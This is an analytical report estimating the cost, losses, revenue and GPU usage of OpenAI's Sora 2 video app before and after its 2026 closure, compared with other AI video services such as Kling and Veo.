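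Newer chips probably made little difference either. Coignion and colleagues assumed that a B200 generates video 2.27 times as fast as an H100. A B200 also cost 1.84 times as much to rent on demand that August, so using one would cut the cost of each clip by about a fifth.

The table's figure of 38% idle time assumes that GPUs reserved for the busiest hours on Sora's website sat unused at quiet times. If OpenAI could quickly move them to ChatGPT or research, Sora's share of the cost would be closer to 45 cents per clip than to 72.

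Failed attempts raise the cost of each usable clip, but not the cost of each generated clip. The filmmaker Paul Trillo used only about 55 of the clips he generated for a music video made with the first Sora, according to fxguide. Some services, such as xAI's Grok Imagine, automatically render several versions of each prompt. Coignion and colleagues counted Grok Imagine's roughly four versions as one video, although the GPUs have to make all of them. The cost per finished video can therefore be several times the cost per generated clip, even when estimates agree on GPU time.

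### A defensible range for Sora 2

A reasonable estimate is that a 10-second Sora 2 clip at 720p cost roughly 20 cents to $1.30 to make. The low end, 22 cents, assumes that Sora 2 was as efficient as Veo 3 appears to be and that its GPUs were idle 38% of the time. The high end is Mathivanan's estimate. The cost would have been much higher only if Sora 2 ran about as slowly as WAN2.1 does on untuned research software, which OpenAI had strong reasons to prevent.

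A cost of 45 to 70 cents is more likely than either end of the range, because it requires only that OpenAI ran Sora about as efficiently as ByteDance seems to run Seedance. This is still a guess, since OpenAI kept the model's size and settings secret. Sound would raise the cost by an unknown amount, and so would running at 30 frames per second, as every Sora clip in the sample of 1,700 did.

The cost of a clip probably changed over the six months. OpenAI could have reduced the GPU time per clip after the launch, but each GPU-hour became more expensive. Judging by contract prices, OpenAI would have needed to cut GPU time per clip by 28% between October and March to keep the cost the same.

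Nobody outside OpenAI has published a GPU time for Sora 2 Pro, so there is too little evidence to estimate its cost separately. At 720p, its price was three times that of the standard model. If its cost was also three times as high, a 10-second clip would have cost between 60 cents and $3.90 to make.

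## How much did Sora cost OpenAI each day, and what did it earn?

Calculating Sora's daily cost from the cost of a clip requires knowing how many clips people made each day, which OpenAI never published. Forbes estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI was spending about $15 million a day on Sora. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that Sora was losing about $1 million a day. The Journal's figure is much more plausible, but it came from one unnamed person, and it is a loss, not the cost of running the service.

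### The $15 million estimate

Forbes started with 4.5 million app users. It assumed that 25% of them were active on a given day and that each active user made 10 clips, then applied Mathivanan's estimate of $1.30 per clip:

4.5 million × 25% × 10 = 11.25 million clips a day

11.25 million × $1.30 = $14.6 million a day

Over a year, that would come to more than $5 billion.

The number of GPUs this would require is a useful check. Mathivanan's $1.30 is based on 40 minutes of GPU time per clip, so 11.25 million clips would need 7.5 million GPU-hours a day. That would take 312,500 GPUs running around the clock. If demand rose and fell during the day as it did on Sora's website, OpenAI would have needed about half a million to cover the busiest hours.

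By comparison, Coignion and colleagues estimated that all the world's text-to-video services needed 72,600 GPUs, including those for training. They assumed shorter clips and more efficient software than Mathivanan did, which explains part of the difference. But Altman said that autumn that OpenAI would not put "tons of compute" into Sora, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 300,000 GPUs.

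The figure of 4.5 million users is probably a count of downloads. Appfigures, which estimates app downloads and spending, put Sora's downloads at about 3 million by the end of October and 3.2 million more in November, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*, so the total would have passed 4.5 million around the middle of November. Many people who downloaded the app had presumably tried it and stopped using it.

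Forbes's 25% allows for that and gives a reasonable result of 1.125 million active users a day. Similarweb, which estimates app and website use, put the peak at about 1 million.

The estimate of 10 clips per person is harder to defend. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the people who built the app said that nearly all users made something on their first day and that 70% did so when they came back. If a million people opened the app each day and 70% of them made clips, those 700,000 would have had to average 16 clips each to reach Forbes's daily total. Some users certainly made that many, since the free limit was then 30 a day, but 16 is a high average.

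If the same 700,000 people had each made three clips a day, the total would have been 2.1 million. At 45 to 70 cents per clip, the more likely cost of a 10-second Sora 2 clip, OpenAI would have spent between $0.9 million and $1.5 million a day. Forbes could therefore have reached a figure 10 to 15 times too large by multiplying a high guess about use by a high estimate of cost, without a huge mistake in either.

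### The $1 million loss

"Sora was losing roughly a million dollars a day," Jin and Toonkel wrote in the Journal, citing a person familiar with the matter, as quoted by Kotaku. A loss is a product's total costs minus its revenue, and Sora's costs could include salaries, training, content moderation and marketing as well as the GPUs that made the clips.

Many outlets reported this loss as a cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* said the app was costing OpenAI that amount, as did 80 Level and Kotaku, which made the claim just above the Journal's own words. Outlook Respawn wrote that OpenAI spent the money "just to keep the servers running", and de Boer's *OpenAI’s Sora Reportedly Burns $1 Million A Day* described all of it as compute costs. The Journal's sentence doesn't support either of these more specific claims.

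Sora's daily running cost could have been lower or higher than its $1 million loss. Total costs must have been higher than the loss, since revenue paid for some of them. But if staff and training made up a large part of the total, OpenAI may have spent well under $1 million a day on generating clips.

We also don't know which period the person had in mind, or how they valued a GPU-hour. Sora had at least twice as many daily users at its peak as near the end, so its daily loss probably changed a good deal. If it lost $1 million every day from the app's launch to the announcement of its closure, the total was about $175 million.

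### What the public feed shows

Coignion and colleagues made the only direct count of Sora's output. They recorded 3.3 million videos from the website's public feed over 54 days between February and April 2026, an average of 61,000 a day. Those videos would have cost OpenAI about $80,000 a day at $1.30 each, or $27,000 to $43,000 a day at 45 to 70 cents each.

The count is a minimum because it leaves out private clips, and it may also leave out most of what people made with Sora 2. OpenAI was still running Sora 1 alongside Sora 2 when the crawl began. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 27 February that OpenAI wanted to stop maintaining both versions at once. According to a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, US users would lose Sora 1 on that date. The notice did not mention users in other countries.

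The clips look more like Sora 1's. Coignion and colleagues found none longer than 20 seconds, the limit for Sora Turbo, while ChatGPT Pro subscribers could make 25-second clips with Sora 2 Pro. Five-second clips made up 76% of the total. If they all came from Sora 1, Sora 2 accounted for at most 24% of the feed, or about 15,000 public clips a day.

In that case, the crawl and the Journal's source may have covered largely different products. Coignion and colleagues have published their crawl data, so somebody could check whether the number of new clips dropped when American users lost Sora 1. The crawl also continued after OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March, and the announcement may have changed how people used the site.

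### What could account for the rest?

Even at $1.30 per clip, the public videos account for only about 8% of a $1 million daily loss. The table shows what OpenAI would have spent on GPU time at several levels of use.

| Clips per day | Cost at $0.45 | Cost at $0.70 | Cost at $1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61,000 (public videos in the crawl) | $27,000 | $43,000 | $79,000 |
| 500,000 (one for each of 500,000 daily users) | $225,000 | $350,000 | $650,000 |
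| 2.5 million (five for each of 500,000 daily users) | $1.1 million | $1.75 million | $3.25 million |
| 11.25 million (Forbes's assumption) | $5.1 million | $7.9 million | $14.6 million |

Private clips could account for the whole gap. At $1.30 each, OpenAI could make about 770,000 clips for $1 million, compared with 61,000 public ones in the crawl, or roughly 12 private clips for every public one. At 45 to 70 cents each, it could make 1.4 to 2.2 million, which is only three to four and a half clips a day for each of 500,000 users. People often try a prompt several times and publish only the best result, or nothing at all. But OpenAI has never published the ratio of private to public clips, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

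API use added to the number of clips but probably not much to the loss. One customer, the video company HeyGen, displayed a running count of the videos made with its service. Coignion and colleagues used it to calculate that HeyGen's customers made about 304,000 videos a day between March and June 2026, five times as many as appeared in Sora's public feed. Sora's share of these is unknown, because HeyGen's editor also sent requests to HeyGen's own models and to those of other companies, including Google's Veo and Kling, which is made by the Chinese company Kuaishou.

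If a 10-second clip cost $1.30 to make, OpenAI lost 30 cents on each one it sold to developers. To lose $900,000 a day this way, it would have needed to sell about 3 million clips a day, ten times HeyGen's entire output. If a clip cost 45 to 70 cents, OpenAI made money on the GPU time it sold through the API, which reduced Sora's loss.

Idle GPUs could explain some of the gap. If OpenAI reserved enough GPUs for the busiest hours on Sora's website and left the spare ones unused at other times, the $80,000 rises to about $130,000. That figure might roughly double if OpenAI was still holding enough GPUs for a million daily users when fewer than half that number came. But OpenAI was short of chips and had good reasons to move idle ones to other work.

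The cost of training is harder to estimate. Coignion and colleagues assumed that a single training run of a text-to-video model uses between 130 and 1,800 megawatt-hours of electricity. If the run used H100s at full power, at $2 an hour each, it would cost between $370,000 and $5.1 million. They also assumed that failed and preliminary runs add between half and six times as much again. At the top of both ranges, developing a model would cost about $36 million, or roughly $200,000 a day if spread over the six months the app was open.

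OpenAI may have spent much more. Coignion and colleagues based their range on published figures, mostly for small open models, because companies don't disclose the training compute of their big commercial models. OpenAI avoided most of the cost of the run it cancelled in March, although the team must have spent something preparing it.

OpenAI has not said how many people worked on Sora. If each employee cost $500,000 a year, every 100 employees would add about $137,000 a day. Sora also needed moderators and lawyers to deal with deepfakes and copyrighted characters. Storing the videos probably cost very little, since storage accounted for less than 0.2% of the electricity in Coignion and colleagues' model.

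Several combinations of these costs would add up to $1 million a day, and the evidence doesn't show which is right. With a million private clips a day, GPU time alone could account for most of the loss. With only 200,000, GPU time for private and public clips together would cost at most about $340,000, and OpenAI would have had to spend heavily on staff, training or idle chips to lose $1 million. The $1 million figure is therefore plausible, but we can't use it to work out how much GPU time Sora took.

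### Users and downloads

Similarweb's estimates of daily users are the best measure of how many people used the app. They peaked at about 1 million, which *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* dates to shortly after the launch, and later fell below 500,000. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users (Ubergizmo, 2026). Daily and weekly counts are not directly comparable, but even at its peak Sora had far fewer users than ChatGPT.

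Downloads peaked later than daily users did, and they count only new installations. Someone who installed Sora in October and used it every day counts once, in October. Neowin gave Appfigures' monthly estimates up to January, and ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months* gave the one for February:

| Month | Downloads | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
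| October 2025 | 2.5 million | 3.0 million |
| November 2025 | 3.2 million | 6.2 million |
| December 2025 | 2.2 million | 8.4 million |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million | 9.6 million |
| February 2026 | 1.1 million | 10.7 million |

Half a million downloads in September looks too high, because the app launched on 30 September and people could use it only by invitation. Some of those downloads probably belong in October. Downloads peaked in November, probably because OpenAI had just released the Android version. By January, Sora had dropped out of the 100 most downloaded iPhone apps in the United States.

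Other outlets published different download totals. ContentGrip put November's total at 3,332,200, a small difference that may be a later revision. Sherwood News reported just over 3 million downloads in December, a third more than Appfigures did. They may have used different estimation methods, since neither Apple nor Google publishes exact counts for individual apps.

De Boer reported 6.1 million downloads for November, nearly twice Appfigures' estimate. That is very close to the total for September, October and November combined, so it was probably a running total mistaken for a single month's. The higher figure made the decline look steeper, with De Boer writing that downloads fell by 82% by February, compared with about 66% on Appfigures' monthly figures.

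Downloads and daily users fell sharply, but OpenAI's computing costs depended on how many clips people made. A few heavy users could keep GPUs busy while thousands of others lost interest. Peebles mentioned these "power users" when OpenAI began charging for extra clips.

### What Sora earned

People spent about $2.1 million in the Sora app over its lifetime, according to an Appfigures estimate reported by Ubergizmo. The $1.4 million given in some articles is the total up to around the end of January. ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success* reported that total along with monthly figures of $540,000 for December and $367,000 for January.

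Subtracting December and January from the $1.4 million leaves about $490,000 for all the earlier months. Spending therefore seems to have peaked in December, a month after downloads did. January's $367,000 averages just under $12,000 a day.

Over the whole period, the app took in about 20 cents per download, less than half of what a single 10-second clip probably cost OpenAI. Nearly everyone who tried the app made at least one clip. If all of January's revenue came from extra clips at the American price of $4 for ten, people bought about 30,000 extra clips a day.

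Most of Sora's revenue came from subscribers to OpenAI's paid plans rather than from in-app purchases, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, included a limited number of 15-second Sora 2 clips at 720p. ChatGPT Pro, at $200 a month, included Sora 2 Pro, with clips of up to 25 seconds at 1080p.

Appfigures' estimate for the Sora app excludes this subscription revenue, and it would be hard to decide how much of it to credit to Sora because each subscription covered ChatGPT, Codex and video together. Someone who subscribed only to make videos added $200 a month to OpenAI's revenue, but someone who already subscribed for ChatGPT and occasionally made a clip added nothing. No outsider knows whether 500 people or 50,000 paid for Pro because of Sora. If 5,000 did, they would have brought in $1 million a month, more than the app earned in its best month.

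Subscribers could also be expensive. In October 2025, Pro users could make 100 clips a day, according to *Sora now lets you pay extra to make more AI videos*. At 45 to 70 cents per clip, a user's full allowance would have cost OpenAI more than the $200 monthly subscription fee within five days. At OpenAI's API prices, a developer would have paid $17.50 for one 25-second clip at 1080p, so a dozen would have cost more than a month's subscription.

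The $2.1 million also excludes API income, because developers paid OpenAI directly and not through an app store. A ten-second Sora 2 clip sold for $1 at full price. If HeyGen's customers had made a tenth of their videos as ten-second Sora clips, HeyGen alone would have paid OpenAI about $30,000 a day, more than twice what the app earned a day in January. Sora's total revenue was therefore at least $2.1 million and could have been several times higher.

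### Comparing cost with revenue

After the closure was announced, several articles compared Sora's daily cost with its total revenue. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026), for example, compared a running cost of $15 million a day with total earnings of $1.4 million. Readers could easily conclude that OpenAI spent ten times Sora's lifetime earnings every day.

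The comparison sets a hypothetical cost for one day, near the height of the app's popularity, against several months of partial revenue. The database company Zilliz went further, dividing $450 million (a month's costs at $15 million a day) by the $2.1 million that the app earned in its lifetime to get a "cost-to-revenue ratio" of 214 to 1.

Comparing cost and revenue over the same period makes the ratio worse. In December the app earned about $17,400 a day from in-app purchases, so a daily cost of $15 million would have been more than 800 times that. But the ratio isn't very informative for any period, because the $15 million was not a measured cost and Sora had revenue besides in-app purchases.

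If we replace the $15 million with the Journal's $1 million, we also have to add revenue back to get the cost, because the $1 million is a loss and OpenAI would already have subtracted revenue to arrive at it. If Sora lost $1 million a day and earned $100,000 from all sources, it cost $1.1 million, or 11 times its revenue. If it earned only the $12,000 a day that people spent in the app in January, it cost about 84 times its revenue. OpenAI was losing a lot relative to what Sora earned in either case, but the ratio depends almost entirely on subscription and API income that nobody outside the company has seen.

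### Free clips and paid extras

OpenAI recognised the problem within a month of launching the app. Before Forbes published its estimate, Peebles called the economics unsustainable and began selling extra clips. He wrote that the team had been "quite amazed" by how much video Sora's heaviest users wanted to make, according to Engadget. He gave no figure for the cost, so his remark can't show whether it was closer to $15 million a day or $1 million.

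Peebles said that people could pay for as many clips as they wanted beyond their 30 free ones a day. At 40 cents each, the extra clips probably would not have covered the cost of their GPU time unless Sora 2 was somewhat more efficient than Seedance 1.5. But the charge gave heavy users a reason to stop generating more.

Peebles warned that OpenAI would reduce the free allowance and told people to "enjoy the crazy usage limits" until then, as quoted in Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that by the time of the closure, app users could make only about five free clips a day. At 45 to 70 cents per clip, the most a non-paying user could cost OpenAI had fallen by five-sixths, from $13.50 to $21 a day down to $2.25 to $3.50.

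In remarks to Forbes that Futurism reprinted, Lloyd Walmsley, an analyst at the financial group Mizuho, called building an audience first and worrying about costs later "a classic internet playbook". The approach suits an ordinary social network, where one person makes a video and thousands watch it. Each extra view costs the company very little, and it can sell advertising beside the video.

Sora's designers said in the Sequoia Capital interview that they built the feed to encourage people to make videos instead of just scrolling, and they regarded the high share of users who did so as a success. Each video took minutes of GPU time, so they were encouraging the most expensive thing a user could do.

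## How much compute did the closure free, and what was it used for?

OpenAI has never disclosed how many chips Sora used or which teams got them afterwards. If the reported loss of $1 million a day was all GPU rental, Sora used about 20,800 GPUs, or just over 1% of OpenAI's total. Their value to OpenAI depended on how much it could earn by using them for something else.

### What an hour of GPU time could earn

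For a company short of chips, the real cost of a clip is what the same GPU time would have earned in its best other use.

OpenAI charged developers $1 for a 10-second Sora 2 clip. If a clip took 40 GPU-minutes, as Mathivanan estimated, one GPU made one and a half clips an hour and brought in $1.50. Renting the GPU cost about $2 an hour, so OpenAI's accounts would show a loss of about 50 cents an hour. If the same GPU could have brought in, say, $5 an hour by serving Codex customers, using it for video would have left OpenAI $3.50 an hour worse off.

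What a GPU earns from text depends on how many tokens it processes and what they sell for. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, an H100 costs a large cloud company $1.17 an hour to own and run, and using it to run DeepSeek R1, an open language model, costs $0.59 per million tokens. The second figure is for prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, with each user receiving 54 tokens a second. Dividing the hourly cost by the cost per million tokens gives about 2 million tokens an hour for each H100.

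Those tokens would sell for about $2.60 at the list prices for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, and about $14 at Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.7. Both amounts assume that the models run as fast as R1 and that the GPU is always fully loaded.

Users of coding agents also pay much less than the list price, because most of their input repeats earlier requests and is discounted. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, estimate that Opus 4.7 earns $0.99 per million tokens in this kind of work, although its list prices are $5 for input and $25 for output. At that rate, 2 million tokens would bring in about $2. But a GPU can probably process far more than 2 million tokens an hour when most of them are already stored, so its hourly earnings should fall by less than the price does.

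Profit margins are a better guide because they already reflect discounts and idle time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, guesses in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that OpenAI has a gross margin of 50% on its GPT models. If GPU rental at $2 an hour is nearly all of the cost, each GPU-hour brings in about $4. Nishball and his co-authors put Anthropic's margin at over 70% by May, up from 38%, which implies almost $7 an hour.

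A GPU serving text therefore probably earned $4 to $7 an hour in spring 2026. The table shows what it would have earned running Sora, based on the estimated range of GPU times for a 10-second clip.

| GPU-minutes per clip | Sold to a developer for $1 | Sold in the app for $0.40 | Free clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (Mathivanan) | $1.50 an hour | $0.60 an hour | $0 |
| 13.4 (as efficient as Seedance 1.5) | $4.48 an hour | $1.79 an hour | $0 |
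| 4 (as efficient as Veo 3) | $15.00 an hour | $6.00 an hour | $0 |

If a clip took 40 GPU-minutes to generate, text was clearly the better use of the chips. But if text earned $4 per GPU-hour, a clip sold for $1 matched it at 15 GPU-minutes. If text earned $7, the clip had to take about 9. OpenAI's video sales through the API may therefore have earned as much per GPU-hour as its language models, and possibly more.

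In the app, though, most people used their free allowance. Subscriptions aside, OpenAI earned nothing from those clips, no matter how efficiently it made them.

On David Senra's podcast on 23 August, Altman repeated that OpenAI had put Codex first because Sora used too much compute, according to *Sora 为什么输给 Codex？* ("Why did Sora lose to Codex?"), an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. The article argues that the two products differed more in how they used compute than in how much they used. A coding agent often stops to run a test or wait for a file, and the GPU can serve other customers in the meantime. A video model keeps its GPUs busy until the clip is finished.

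Like batching, this helps explain why text can be cheap to serve, but it doesn't show that video wastes GPU time. A GPU that is always making clips is fully used. Video is the worse choice only if customers pay less for the video a GPU makes in an hour than for the text it could make in that time.

### How many GPUs did Sora use?

At $2 an hour, a GPU costs $48 a day, so $1 million a day rents about 20,800 GPUs. The true number could be lower or higher, because the $1 million is a loss, not a running cost.

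OpenAI has disclosed the size of its computing fleet only as electric power. In January 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it was about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, up from 0.6 in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, counting each faster chip as more than one H100. By that measure, 20,800 GPUs were 1.2% of the fleet.

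Two rough checks give similar results. At 1,300 watts each, including cooling, 20,800 H100s need 27 megawatts, or 1.4% of OpenAI's capacity. A cost of $1 million a day is $365 million a year, which is 2.3% of the $16 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 and 0.7% of the $50 billion Brockman expected it to spend in 2026.

Other assumptions about Sora's use give very different shares:

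| Assumption | GPUs running all day | Share of 1.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| 61,000 clips a day (the public feed), 13.4 GPU-minutes each | 570 | 0.03% |
| 500,000 clips a day, 13.4 GPU-minutes each | 4,700 | 0.3% |
| $1 million a day, all of it GPU rental | 20,800 | 1.2% |
| Forbes's 11.25 million clips a day, 40 GPU-minutes each | 312,500 | 18% |

The last row would have given Sora nearly a fifth of OpenAI's chips, which is another reason to doubt Forbes's estimate.

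Even 1.2% of OpenAI's compute was a lot for an audience as small as Sora's. Heim mentioned reports that OpenAI used about 60% of its compute for research and development. If so, roughly 680,000 H100-equivalents were serving customers, and Sora had 3% of them. By then, Sora had less than a thousandth as many daily users as ChatGPT had weekly users.

Sora also earned very little from those chips. In January people spent about $12,000 a day in the app, or 2.4 cents per GPU-hour if Sora used 20,800 GPUs. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, or about $1.34 per H100-equivalent hour across the whole fleet. The figure rises to about $3.36 if we count only the 40% of the fleet that may have been serving customers, even though most of ChatGPT's users paid nothing.

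But closing Sora freed little compute compared with what OpenAI was adding. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during 2025, an average of about 3,600 a day. At that rate, OpenAI added capacity equal to Sora's every six days.

If OpenAI's models ran as efficiently as DeepSeek R1 does on H100s, the 20,800 freed GPUs could process about 1 trillion tokens a day, almost 5% of what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens was growing tenfold a year, or 5% about every eight days, so it would quickly use up the freed capacity.

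### The cancelled training run

OpenAI also saved the compute it would have used to train its next video model, but no figure for this is public. The figure of 20,800 GPUs excludes that compute because it is based on what Sora was losing while it was open.

Published figures for other models are a weak guide. The top of Coignion and colleagues' range for developing a video model is equivalent to about 18 million H100-hours, or 8,200 H100s running for three months. A model meant for ChatGPT's audience could have needed several times as many chips.

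These chips may also have been more useful than those that served the app. Friar wrote that OpenAI trains its leading models on "premium hardware" and serves large volumes of ordinary requests on cheaper equipment. A large training run needs many fast chips connected in one place. If OpenAI had reserved such a group for the video model, it could have used the whole group for another training run or to serve Spud. OpenAI has not said whether it had already set the chips aside or where they were.

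### What limited the gain

OpenAI still needed GPUs for the app until 26 April and for the API until 24 September, and its fleet was growing. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet had been growing fourfold a year. If that continued, 20,800 GPUs were only about 0.8% of the total when the app closed.

The research team also kept an undisclosed amount of compute for robotics, which Brockman told Kantrowitz would clearly be "a transformative application".

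Chips suited to making video were not necessarily suited to serving text. In the SemiAnalysis comparison, text from DeepSeek R1 costs $0.59 per million tokens on an H100 but $0.082 on a GB200 NVL72, a system that links 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Each of those chips processes about 11 times as many tokens an hour as an H100. For video, a Blackwell chip's advantage is only about 2.3-fold in Coignion and colleagues' model.

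OpenAI therefore had good reason to run Sora on its older chips and keep the newer ones for language models. If it did, closing Sora freed the chips that were least useful for Codex. If Sora ran on Blackwell systems, closing it freed chips that could produce about seven times as much text as the older ones for the same money. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which chips Sora used.

Moving chips between products also takes some work. 雷峰网 explains that a company normally keeps a model's weights loaded on a fixed group of GPUs, so video and text run on separate groups. To use Sora's GPUs for ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI would have had to remove Sora and load a language model. Large AI companies do this routinely, but they can't do it for every short pause in demand.

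OpenAI probably rented most of its chips on long contracts, so it would have kept paying for the GPUs that Sora no longer used. It gained whatever it earned or produced by using those GPUs elsewhere, which was not necessarily worth $1 million a day.

### Spud, Codex and the continuing shortage

Spud was almost certainly the code name for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Spud was reportedly weeks from completion when OpenAI closed Sora, and Brockman called it a new base model that drew on about two years of research. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published on 29 April, calls GPT-5.5 the company's "latest and smartest model yet" but doesn't mention the name Spud.

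OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on GB200 systems at its data center in Abilene, Texas. Pretraining ended before OpenAI announced Sora's closure, so the chips freed by the closure can't have contributed to it. OpenAI could have used them for the later stages of training or to serve the finished model.

Codex's weekly users increased fivefold in early 2026, while the Sora app was still open, so the chips freed by closing Sora can't explain that growth. Those chips may have helped OpenAI serve more Codex customers from May, but OpenAI was also improving its models and adding far more compute from other sources.

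Business revenue seems to have grown faster than consumer revenue. Friar said the two were "getting pretty balanced, about 50-50", in an interview summarised in The AI Corner's *OpenAI's $122B masterclass*. OpenAI wanted this shift when it closed Sora, but nothing published shows that the closure caused it.

OpenAI described its compute more confidently to investors than to the public. In April it sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI compared its 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 with an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic, and said it had identified more than 8 gigawatts of capacity and planned to have 30 by 2030. In a passage quoted by The Edge Singapore, it argued that its lead over Anthropic mattered because "compute is now a product constraint".

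The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI could have more chips than Anthropic and still have too few for everything it wanted to do. But the memo makes it harder to see Sora's closure as an emergency response to running out of compute. OpenAI had a large supply of chips, expected it to grow quickly, and preferred to use it for other products.

The shortage continued after Sora closed. On 29 April OpenAI wrote that it had added more than 3 gigawatts to its American data center commitments in 90 days and that demand was still accelerating. OpenAI could not use this planned capacity that spring, but it was more than 100 times the power that 20,800 H100s need. In July Altman was still saying that OpenAI had badly underestimated its need for compute, and in November the company limited its Dots agents to subscribers on expensive plans.

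OpenAI was also developing its own chip, Jalapeño, and published the chip's first measured results in August. Friar (2026) argued in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that hardware designed for OpenAI's own work would be faster and more efficient. Giving up video probably made such a chip easier to design, since nearly all of OpenAI's remaining products used the GPT architecture.

### The talks on reviving Sora

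In September 2026, Katzenberg, Peebles and Jaswa's startup was planning to train its own video models and try to win over filmmakers, and it was talking to investors, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*. 智东西 reported that Andreessen Horowitz was one of those investors. Katzenberg and Jaswa already ran an investment firm together, WndrCo.

Katzenberg discussed his plans publicly that month, but he spoke as a film producer. In *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio* (Waxman, 2026), he said he wanted to make good films and television shows with AI, and argued that lower costs would lead to more films and more jobs.

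By 13 October, when The Information reported the talks with OpenAI, the founders were considering adapting Sora instead of training their first model from scratch. Peebles had led Sora's development, so giving him access to the weights would reveal less than giving them to a stranger. If the startup ran Sora on GPUs it rented itself, OpenAI could profit through its shares in the startup while giving up almost nothing.

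The same report said OpenAI was taking on side projects again. According to the 智东西 summary, the company had restarted its robotics program and hired a co-founder of the membership site Patreon to lead a new group for "creator products", and it was pursuing an expensive plan for personal devices. By then OpenAI was evidently willing to spend money and staff time on new projects, but it was discussing a plan for another company to sell Sora.

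No deal was public by early December 2026. A later newsletter from The Information, *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off*, still described the startup as a new film company that Katzenberg and Peebles were about to launch. Without an agreement, Sora would probably stay closed.

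## Why did other companies keep offering AI video?

Google, xAI, ByteDance and Kuaishou all kept developing AI video after OpenAI gave it up, so high computing costs alone can't explain Sora's closure. Kuaishou's video service, Kling, also lost money in 2025, about $750,000 a day compared with the $1 million a day that Sora reportedly lost. But Kling earned far more than the Sora app did, and Kuaishou had fewer profitable uses for its chips than OpenAI did.

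### Volumes and revenue

Coignion and colleagues collected the video counts that six companies had published and converted them to yearly rates. xAI's Grok Imagine made about 3.8 billion videos a year, more than 60% of all the videos they could count. Google's Veo made about 660 million a year in Flow, the company's filmmaking tool. That figure comes from an October 2025 announcement and leaves out Veo clips made elsewhere, such as in the Gemini app.

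Grok Imagine makes roughly four versions of each video, so xAI's GPUs may have produced about 15 billion clips a year. If each clip took two minutes on an H100, the average in Coignion and colleagues' model, xAI would have needed 60,000 GPUs running continuously, at a cost of about $1 billion a year. Its clips may cost much less than that average, but at this volume the total would still be large.

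Both video counts and revenue figures are available for four smaller services. *Kuaishou Ramps Up AI Commercialization as Kling Revenue Hits $150 Million* (Caixin Global, 2026) gives Kling's revenue, and Digital Today gives nine months of revenue for Hailuo, the video service of the Chinese company MiniMax. The other two revenue figures are estimates by the research firm Sacra. *Higgsfield at $230M ARR* (Sacra, 2026) gives the one for Higgsfield, a service popular with marketers, and *Why Sora failed* (Asplund, 2026) reports the one for the fourth service.

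| Service | Videos a year | Yearly revenue | Revenue per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeyGen | 111 million | $95 million | $0.86 |
| Kling | 360 million | $150 million | $0.42 |
| Higgsfield | 560 million | $230 million | $0.41 |
| Hailuo | 430 million | $23 million | $0.05 |

These averages are rough because the counts and the revenue cover different periods. Kling's 360 million videos is close to its yearly average since it launched in June 2024. If it made most of its videos in 2025, its revenue per video that year was closer to 25 cents. Sacra also reports that Higgsfield handled 3 million "generations" a day, about twice the rate in the table. That number may include still images.

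These averages cover both free and paid clips. Across all its users, Kling earned about as much per video as OpenAI charged for an extra clip in the Sora app, where most clips were free. Hailuo's average of 5 cents per video is less than the 7 cents of GPU time that an average clip needs in Coignion and colleagues' model. Digital Today reported that MiniMax, the company behind Hailuo, was still losing money overall.

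Runway, an American company that makes AI video tools for filmmakers, had annualised revenue of about $90 million, by Asplund's estimate, up 180% in a year. Investors valued it at around $5.3 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Kuaishou plans to spin off Kling AI in $2 billion funding round* (2026).

### Does Kling make a profit?

Kling provides unusually good evidence on whether AI video is profitable, because Kuaishou is listed in Hong Kong and had to disclose Kling's losses when it sold part of the business to investors.

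Kling's revenue grew quickly at first. Kuaishou's *Kling AI Annualized Revenue Run Rate Hits USD240 Million in December 2025* (2026) explains that the company calculated the annualized rate by multiplying that month's revenue of more than $20 million by 12. The rate had been $100 million in March 2025. It passed $300 million in January 2026 and reached about $500 million in March, the month OpenAI announced that it would close Sora.

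Growth then seems to have stalled. Kling earned more than 650 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to Kuaishou (2026), and more than 850 million in the second, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026). The second-quarter figure is equivalent to roughly $500 million a year, the rate Kling had already reached in March. DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* cited a broker's forecast of about 850 million yuan for the third quarter as well. Kuaishou's chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, said sales improved after the full release of a new model, Kling 4.0, but that release came in October, after the third quarter had ended.

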